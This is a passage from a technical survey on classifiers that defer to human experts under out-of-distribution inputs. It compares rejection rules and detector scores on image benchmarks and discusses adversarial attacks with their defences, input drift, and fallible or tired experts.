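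On ImageNet, the outcome depended on the detector score. With the residual score, the additive rule did better than SIRC on five of eight collections, including photographs of faces (0.145 against 0.178), and worse on the other three. Its worst result was 0.378 on ImageNet-O, close to what random rejection would give, while SIRC scored 0.327. With the other detector score, the sum of absolute feature values, the additive rule did worse than both SIRC and confidence alone on all eight collections, although the same score had improved on confidence in all five CIFAR-100 tests.

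Narasimhan and colleagues explain that these detector scores work poorly on some of the collections. A bad score worsens the result more in a sum than in SIRC, which relies almost entirely on confidence unless the detector score is unusually low.

The retest by Li and colleagues found hardly any benefit from SIRC or the additive rule on ImageNet. With DeiT-B, both had slightly higher failure shares than confidence alone. On CIFAR-100, the additive rule with the sum of absolute feature values gave almost the same results as confidence alone. This may be because the rule's detector term almost vanishes when the detector score is large. A designer can check for this by comparing the typical sizes of the rule's two terms before testing it.

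In 2024, Franc and colleagues compared the same two forms on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. They weighted ID errors and OOD acceptance equally and averaged the SCOD risk over all ID acceptance rates. With existing detector scores, SIRC's best risk was slightly lower than the sum's on the two near OOD collections (for example, 17.0% against 17.4% on SSB-hard), but the sum's was lower on the three far OOD collections (for example, 7.0% against 9.5% on textures). With a density ratio estimated by POSCOD, the sum had the lower risk on all five collections, at 4.2% to 7.4% compared with 8.0% to 14.3% for SIRC.

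Most of that last gap probably comes from SIRC's default settings. In a separate comparison, Franc and colleagues estimated the density ratio from clean OOD samples. On SSB-hard, SIRC's risk was 13.2% with its default settings and 6.6% with the settings that worked best on the test data. The sum's risk was 6.1% with the weight calculated from the user's costs and 5.9% with the best weight. Nobody can tune a deployed system on its future inputs, so the main practical advantage of the sum is that its formula gives a good weight without tuning.

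The same tests support the theory that a rejector needs both a confidence term and a density-ratio term. The POSCOD density ratio alone did worse than confidence on four of the five collections because it doesn't detect ordinary mistakes. Adding the two terms lowered risk by 41% to 64% compared with the better one alone.

### What OOD examples are worth

Narasimhan and colleagues also estimated density ratios from unlabelled samples, and their CIFAR-100 results depended heavily on which OOD inputs a sample contained. In the table below, the black-box rule uses ID data and the residual score. The next two columns use samples that are 90% OOD, with OOD images from a different source than the test images. The last column uses a sample that is only 10% OOD, but its OOD images come from the same collection as the test images.

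| OOD test images | Confidence | Black-box rule | Ratio, random web images | Ratio, OpenImages | Ratio, same collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.307 | 0.205 | 0.289 | 0.315 | 0.221 |
| Places | 0.338 | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.182 | 0.199 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.323 | 0.240 | 0.243 | 0.267 | 0.209 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 0.388 | 0.321 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.215 |
| Textures | 0.344 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.292 | 0.218 |

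Training with OOD examples from the wrong source can be worse than training with none. On house numbers, the ratio trained with OpenImages did worse than confidence alone, while the black-box rule, which used no OOD images, did best. On places, replacing random web images with OpenImages lowered the result from 0.305 to 0.182, a larger change than switching between SIRC and the additive rule made in any of these tests. Designers who plan to train on chosen outliers should therefore try several sources and keep at least one unrelated collection for testing.

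When the sample contained OOD images from the test collection, the estimated ratio did better than the black-box rule on every collection except house numbers, even though only 10% of the sample was OOD. On places and on the resized scenes, however, a sample with 90% OOD images from OpenImages did better than one with 10% from the test collection. This may be because the OpenImages sample contained far more OOD images.

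Franc and colleagues found larger benefits on ImageNet. They trained POSCOD on unlabelled samples that were half OOD. The table gives the average SCOD risk, with the middle column showing the best result for any existing detector score in their main comparison, whether used alone, added to confidence or combined with it using SIRC.

| OOD collection | Confidence | Best existing score | POSCOD |
|---|---|---|---|
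| SSB-hard (near) | 17.5% | 17.0% | 6.4% |
| NINCO (near) | 13.6% | 13.0% | 7.4% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 9.4% | 6.8% | 4.2% |
| Textures (far) | 12.2% | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 11.1% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

Existing scores barely improved on confidence for the near OOD collections, which agrees with the ResNet-18 and DeiT-B results of Li and colleagues. POSCOD reduced the risk by a further 63% on SSB-hard and 43% on NINCO, compared with 25% to 38% on the far collections. It uses the classifier's own features, so those features already contained much of the information needed to recognise near OOD images, but the existing scores lacked information about which differences mattered.

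These figures overstate performance on new kinds of input, because the OOD images in training and testing came from the same collections. The sample was also half OOD, a much larger share than in most deployment logs, although Franc and colleagues report that their results hold across a wide range of OOD shares.

Labelling the OOD examples brought little benefit in these tests. On four of the five collections, POSCOD's ratio, estimated from an unlabelled mixture, gave a lower risk than a ratio estimated from clean OOD samples. The corrected sigmoid contributed to this, since replacing it with an ordinary sigmoid raised the additive rule's risk by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points. SIRC, however, did better with the ordinary sigmoid, and on iNaturalist its risk was then 4.3%, compared with 5.2% for the additive rule. It is therefore worth comparing the two rules again after changing how the ratio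 is estimated.

Neither Narasimhan and colleagues nor Franc and colleagues included WOODS in their main comparisons, so their results don't show whether estimating the ratio works better than WOODS, which avoids estimating it.

A designer with no OOD examples may be able to improve near OOD detection by looking at parts of an object. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list the visible parts of each known class and a vision-language model to find them in the image. The detector then checks whether each part looks right and whether the parts fit together. It needs no further training, and it cut the OOD acceptance rate by about 55% on a benchmark of similar bird species. A relative reduction of that size would take a rate of 40% to 18%, still far above a tolerance of 5%. The method does not include deferral.

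### Tests of the tolerance itself

Charusaie and Samadi's fairness experiments tested their algorithm but not the OOD tolerance. They used COMPAS (records on criminal defendants), ACSIncome (US census data), and Hatespeech (social media posts). The algorithm violated its limits less than earlier learning-to-defer methods did, and it could control several limits at once.

This is good evidence that multipliers can enforce a limit on a system that includes an expert. But a fairness limit is easier to estimate than an OOD tolerance. To compare the rates of positive predictions in two demographic groups, the algorithm weights each person by 1 divided by their group's share of the data. If a group makes up 20% of the data, each member has a weight of 5, which the designer can find by counting. For an OOD tolerance, the designer has to estimate the weight, g(x), separately for every input, and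 it may have no upper limit. An OOD tolerance is simpler in one respect, because it depends only on who answers each input, while a fairness limit also depends on what the expert decides.

Yamada and colleagues' tests of ASAT, described earlier, come closer because they enforced an OOD tolerance. But the expert in those tests only labelled inputs as ID or OOD, so the tests don't measure how accurate a system is when the expert also has to classify the deferred inputs.

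The image benchmarks can't settle the question either, because their summary figures combine the OOD acceptance rate with the error rate on accepted ID images. On SSB-hard, Franc and colleagues report a SCOD risk of 13.9% for the sum of the two scores when the system accepts 90% of ID images, with settings tuned for that point. This risk is the average of the two rates, so the rates add up to about 28%. The system would accept 18% of the OOD images if the classifier mislabelled 10% of the accepted ID images, and 8% if it mislabelled 20%. Both OOD acceptance rates exceed a tolerance of 0.05. Confidence alone was much worse, with a risk of 45.3% at the same ID acceptance rate. Even if the classifier mislabelled 20% of the accepted ID images, the system would accept about 71% of the OOD images.

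Almost all of these results come from images. Charusaie and Samadi used a text dataset, Hatespeech, but they used it to test fairness limits. The deferral rule applies to any type of input, so a text classifier or a language model that chooses among fixed labels could use it unchanged. The choice of detector score is less likely to carry over, because one score helped on every CIFAR-100 test but made the additive rule worse than plain confidence on every ImageNet test.

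## Attackers, changing inputs and fallible experts

Testing shows only that a system meets its tolerance for one distribution of OOD inputs. In use, an attacker may choose the inputs, the mix of inputs may change, or the expert may be wrong about deferred inputs. Monitoring the deferral rate catches some of these failures, but others leave it unchanged or even lower it.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

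The OOD acceptance rate is an average over P_out, but an attacker needs only one kind of OOD input that the classifier answers. With δ = 0.05, the classifier in the running example answers every type A input, which make up 5% of OOD inputs. An attacker who learns to produce type A inputs gets all of them answered. If the attacker adds ten of them to every 1,000 inputs, 100 of which were already OOD, the OOD acceptance rate rises from 5% to 13.6%.

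An attacker can also disguise an unfamiliar input. A detector calculates its score from the pixels, so someone who knows the network can work out which tiny change to each pixel makes the image look more familiar, apply it, and repeat. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, ran 40 such steps against detectors for CIFAR-10 classifiers. When each colour value could move by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability was 0.58, averaged over the OOD collections. With a limit of 8 it was 0.04, so the disguised OOD images nearly always looked more familiar than ordinary ones. At that limit, a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted practically all the disguised ones.

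Attackers can also do the opposite and flood the expert with needless deferrals, which takes little skill. At three minutes each, 200 obviously strange inputs take the expert ten hours. An attacker who can alter other people's inputs can also make ordinary images look unfamiliar. In the same tests, with a limit of 8, this attack lowered the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability to 0.28.

Flooding can make it easier for disguised inputs to get through. If staff lower the multiplier k to clear the backlog, the classifier starts answering unfamiliar inputs. A cap on all rejections has the same effect automatically. It is safer to limit how many deferrals one user or device can cause and to make the excess wait. A flood is easy to notice because the deferral rate jumps, but that rate doesn't reveal disguised inputs, which the system treats as ordinary.

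Stoica and colleagues propose a defence, ROSS, that scores 25 noisy copies of each input. It takes the median score and raises it if the 25 scores are close together, because scores for OOD inputs tend to vary more. An input gets this bonus only if its median is above the lowest 5% of ID medians, so OOD inputs with consistently low scores don't benefit. Combined with fDBD, a score based on the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, ROSS had an AUROC of 0.59 against the strongest attacks in either direction. Without ROSS, fDBD had 0.18 against disguised OOD images and 0.36 against altered ordinary ones.

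Protection in both directions matters for deferral. PRO, an earlier method, perturbs OOD inputs to lower their scores. On CIFAR-100, with a limit of 4, it improved fDBD's AUROC against altered ordinary images from 0.33 to 0.39 but worsened it against disguised OOD images from 0.30 to 0.28. ROSS did better in both directions, but on CIFAR-10 even the weakest attack got 51% of disguised OOD images past the 95% threshold, far above a tolerance of 5%. The attacks followed the gradients of the underlying score, so an attacker who targets the whole defence may do better.

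### Certified detection

Defences that survive known attacks often fail against better ones. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retrained two published defences for CIFAR-10, ACET and ATOM, and attacked them with a wider set of methods. When the unfamiliar inputs were images of house numbers, the attacks reduced ACET's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.05 and ATOM's from 0.94 to 0.24. A certificate avoids this problem because it gives a mathematical bound that holds for every change to the input up to a stated size, including changes that no existing attack would find.

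Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, obtained such bounds with interval bound propagation. The method replaces each pixel with the range of values an attacker could give it, then computes the resulting ranges layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output lies between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The last layer gives an upper limit on the classifier's confidence, and training lowers this limit on OOD examples. The ranges become loose in deep networks, so the method needs shallow ones. In the later comparison by Meinke and colleagues, these networks were only about 87% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% for an ordinary classifier.

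Their own method, ProoD, applies the bounds to a small separate network that estimates the probability that an input is ID. The classifier itself can then be of any design. If q is the highest value this probability can take within the permitted changes, and there are L labels, the system's confidence can't exceed

1/L + (1 − 1/L) · q.

With ten labels and q = 0.2, the limit is 0.28, so a system that defers when confidence is below 0.5 will defer the input no matter how the attacker alters it within the permitted range.

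The same bound could protect the deferral rule. If the separate network gives ID and OOD examples equal weight, q = 0.2 makes the estimate of g(x) at least 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With k = 0.3, the penalty for answering is then at least 1.2, which is more than any possible advantage of the classifier over the expert. Meinke and colleagues used confidence thresholds and didn't test the bound with a deferral rule.

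ProoD kept the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy at 95.0%. On house numbers, its AUROC was 0.983 without an attack and at least 0.533 under any change of up to 1% of the pixel range. Ordinary outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.973 without an attack and 0 with one. ProoD's certificate covers only small pixel changes to the OOD images tested, not new kinds of OOD input or larger alterations, such as an object pasted into the picture. It also doesn't protect ordinary inputs, so it can't prevent flooding.

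A user with a set tolerance for errors needs a limit on how many disguised inputs can get through at a usable threshold. A certificate can provide this limit in principle. If the certified bound shows that none of 59 independent OOD examples can cross a fixed threshold, then with 95% confidence at most about 5% of such inputs can. But Meinke and colleagues found that no method, including theirs, gave a useful bound on the OOD acceptance rate at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) also reports that certified defences performed worse than networks trained on attacked examples when colour values could change by 8.

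### Attacks on learned deferral

With several experts, an attacker can also influence who receives an input. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies systems whose classifier and experts are already fixed, so only the rejector is learned. One attack alters the input to maximize the loss from the rejector's choice. Another steers the input to a chosen expert, for instance a specialist who is paid per case and shares the proceeds with the attacker.

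*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended these attacks to systems that learn to classify and defer together, where one alteration can change both the label and the decision to defer. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system. The targeted attack sends CIFAR-100 images to a weak expert, and in the other tests it targets a randomly chosen label or expert.

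| System | No attack | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two-stage, standard | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, two-stage, defended | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10, one-stage, standard | 82.7% | 27.5% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-10, one-stage, defended | 75.6% | 52.0% | 68.7% |
| Skin images, one-stage, standard | 83.4% | 30.8% | 27.1% |
| Skin images, one-stage, defended | 81.8% | 71.1% | 80.7% |

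Both defences add a penalty during training. For each possible action, the algorithm searches for the small alteration to the input that most changes the gaps between that action's score and the others, and training then reduces this change. With ten labels, three experts and ten search steps, the search makes one pass through the data take 131 times the usual computation.

Under certain conditions on the network, these defences guarantee that a system that nearly minimises the theoretical training loss also comes close to the lowest achievable worst-case deferral loss. That lowest loss may still be high, and the theorem doesn't certify the decision on any single input. Both studies also alter ordinary inputs and have no OOD tolerance, so they don't show how often a disguised OOD input would get past the rejector.

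### When the mix of inputs changes

The expert's workload can grow without an attacker. If the OOD share in the running example rises from 10% to 30%, deferrals rise from 365 to 495 per 1,000 inputs under the same rule. At three minutes each, the expert's time rises from 18 to 25 hours. The OOD acceptance rate is still 5%, but the classifier now answers 15 OOD inputs instead of 5, and failures among its answers rise from 2.8% to 4.9%. Keeping the number of OOD inputs it answers at 5 would require a tolerance of 0.017, and the system would then defer 832 of every 1,000 inputs.

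Counting deferrals each day is enough to detect a change this large. It raises the deferral rate by 13 percentage points, while chance alone moves the rate by about 1.5 points over 1,000 inputs. If the OOD share rises only from 10% to 12%, the deferral rate rises by 1.3 points, and detecting that reliably takes about 12,000 inputs.

However, the count doesn't show the cause. The table compares several changes in the running example, with the rule for δ = 0.05 held fixed.

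| Change | Deferred per 1,000 | OOD share of deferred inputs | OOD share of answered inputs | OOD acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 365 | 26% | 0.8% | 5% |
| OOD share rises to 30% | 495 | 58% | 3.0% | 5% |
| Type B grows from 25% to 39.4% of ID inputs | 495 | 19% | 1.0% | 5% |
| A new kind of OOD input arrives | 365 | 33% | 9.8% | 34% |
| OOD inputs of types A and C swap frequencies | 290 | 7% | 11% | 80% |
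| OOD inputs stop arriving | 300 | 0% | 0% | – |

If the expert marks each deferred input as ID or OOD, the labels distinguish the two cases with 495 deferrals. An increase in OOD inputs is a reason to find their source, while an increase in type B inputs may be a reason to retrain the classifier on more of them.

The new kind of OOD input is harder to notice. Suppose the system defers 36.5% of these inputs, the same share as it defers overall. Then the deferral rate stays at 36.5% however many arrive, while the classifier answers the other 63.5% of them. In the table, one such input arrives for every ten others, and the OOD acceptance rate rises to 34%.

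A fall in deferrals can be even more misleading. When types A and C swap frequencies among OOD inputs, the classifier answers 80% of those inputs and the expert's queue gets shorter. Staff could easily conclude that unfamiliar inputs had stopped coming, because a sample of 1,000 is too small to distinguish 290 deferrals from 300.

Finding these failures requires auditing a random sample of the inputs that the classifier answered, as some systems do to update their thresholds. Reviewing only the least confident answers would miss the OOD inputs that look most familiar. If the expert spends two and a half hours reviewing 50 answered inputs, the chance of finding three or more OOD inputs is below 1% before the new kind of input arrives and 88% afterward.

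To catch changes that affect every input, an audit should record the classifier's errors as well as whether each input is ID or OOD. After a change of camera like the one that reduced Wundram and Baumgartner's glaucoma classifiers to near guessing, the expert could find many wrong labels in the audit but no new diseases.

A detector that outputs the probability that an input is ID also needs an adjustment when the OOD share changes. Meinke and colleagues show that if the ID and OOD distributions stay the same, the odds of being ID are multiplied by the same factor for every input. When the OOD share rises from 10% to 30%, the factor is (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.3) = 0.26, so an ID probability of 0.90 becomes 0.70. The density ratio g(x) doesn't include the OOD share, so a rule based on it doesn't need this adjustment.

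### Experts who don't know the answer either

Meeting the tolerance doesn't ensure that the expert can classify the OOD inputs they receive. If the expert in the running example is right on half of them, a system with δ = 0.05 still gives wrong answers to 52.5% of OOD inputs, made up of the 5% that the classifier answers and half of the 95% that it defers. A radiologist who recognises a familiar disease in a badly exposed X-ray may know nothing about a disease that is new to the hospital.

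Experiments on deferral provide little evidence about how accurate experts are on OOD inputs. The two studies of attacks, for instance, used trained networks or random draws as experts. A user can measure an expert's accuracy by mixing OOD inputs that have known answers into the expert's normal queue. With 100 such inputs, an accuracy estimate of about 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

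If the expert turns out to be weak, the designer can limit wrong answers to OOD inputs instead of limiting who gives them. This adds a third action, refusing to answer. Write e_out(x) for the expert's accuracy on OOD inputs that look like x, and assume that the classifier is always wrong on OOD inputs. By the same derivation as before, the system takes the action with the largest value:

- answering: t(x) − k · g(x)
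- deferring: e(x) − k · g(x) · (1 − e_out(x))
- refusing: 0

With e_out(x) = 0.5 and k = 0.11, the system answers type A, defers type B and refuses type C. The share of OOD inputs that get a wrong answer falls from 52.5% to 12.5%. The share of ordinary inputs that get a right answer also falls, from 92.85% to 88.6%, because the system refuses ordinary type C inputs, most of which the expert would have classified correctly. This version also needs more data than the original constraint, since estimating e_out(x) requires OOD inputs with true labels and expert answers.

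When several experts are available, the right one for an unfamiliar input may be a rarely needed specialist, whom some training methods overlook. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) analyse a method that rewards only the highest-scoring correct expert on each example and lowers the scores of the others, even those who were also right. An expert with a small early lead can therefore keep the highest score while a specialist's score falls. Their alternative estimates each expert's accuracy separately, and it preserved rare specialists in synthetic tests. It still learns these accuracies from the training distribution, so a specialist in inputs that never occur there would need a separate routing rule.

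The system can also give the expert more information. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) describes a system that chooses both an expert and an extra source for that expert to consult, such as retrieved documents. A source is worth using when it lowers the expert's expected loss by more than its fee. For unfamiliar inputs, the difficulty is again estimation, because the system has to predict this benefit before it sees what the source contains.

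### Tired and absent experts

An expert's accuracy on ordinary inputs also varies over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper also identifies nine people in an image-labelling project who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

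Its remedy, EDA-L2D, gives the rejector a memory of whether the expert's recent answers were right. On CIFAR-10, with a simulated expert whose accuracy followed that of a real annotator who tired sharply, system accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7%. With the annotator's real answers, the gain was 3.8 points. Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue, since withholding all feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

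Such a rejector can violate an OOD tolerance if the designer leaves k unchanged. In the running example, k = 0.005 meets δ = 0.05 because, for type C inputs, the expert's accuracy of 0.85 plus a penalty of 0.08 exceeds the classifier's 0.90. If fatigue lowers the expert's accuracy by ten points, the sum falls to 0.83 and the classifier starts answering type C, which raises the OOD acceptance rate to 0.85. With k = 0.1, the penalty is 1.6, so the system still defers type C. When the expert is rested, both values of k give the same decisions. A designer with a range of suitable multipliers should therefore avoid the low end.

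The system learns about the expert only from the inputs it defers, so if it stops deferring, it can't detect that the expert has recovered. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* suggests occasional deferrals to gather feedback. An OOD tolerance keeps the system deferring some inputs, but the expert's results on unfamiliar inputs may not reliably indicate its accuracy on ordinary ones.

The set of available experts can also change. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) treats that set as part of each input, so the system chooses only among experts who are available. The system updates as inputs arrive, using only feedback on whether the action it took was right. Under several assumptions, its average loss approaches that of the best fixed linear rule, even if an adversary chose the sequence of inputs in advance. Convergence can be slow, since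 halving the guaranteed limit on the gap between the two losses may take eight times as many inputs.

The method also has to try random actions to learn, which conflicts with an OOD tolerance. With ten labels and two available experts, ten of the twelve possible actions are answers from the classifier. If the system acts at random on 6% of inputs, it answers about 5% of OOD inputs through random actions alone, which uses up the entire tolerance of δ = 0.05. A designer who needs the tolerance could restrict random actions to inputs with a low density ratio.

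When nobody competent is available, the system needs some action other than returning the classifier's label. Bitterwolf and colleagues mention switching to a safe state as an alternative to human intervention. For an X-ray, this could mean holding the image for a specialist or repeating the scan, and for an online shop, telling the customer that the product wasn't recognised. A moving car can't just wait for help, so its safe state is a manoeuvre such as slowing down and pulling over. Held inputs also need a deadline and a named person to receive them, because leaving an urgent X-ray in a queue overnight may harm the patient as much as a wrong label would.
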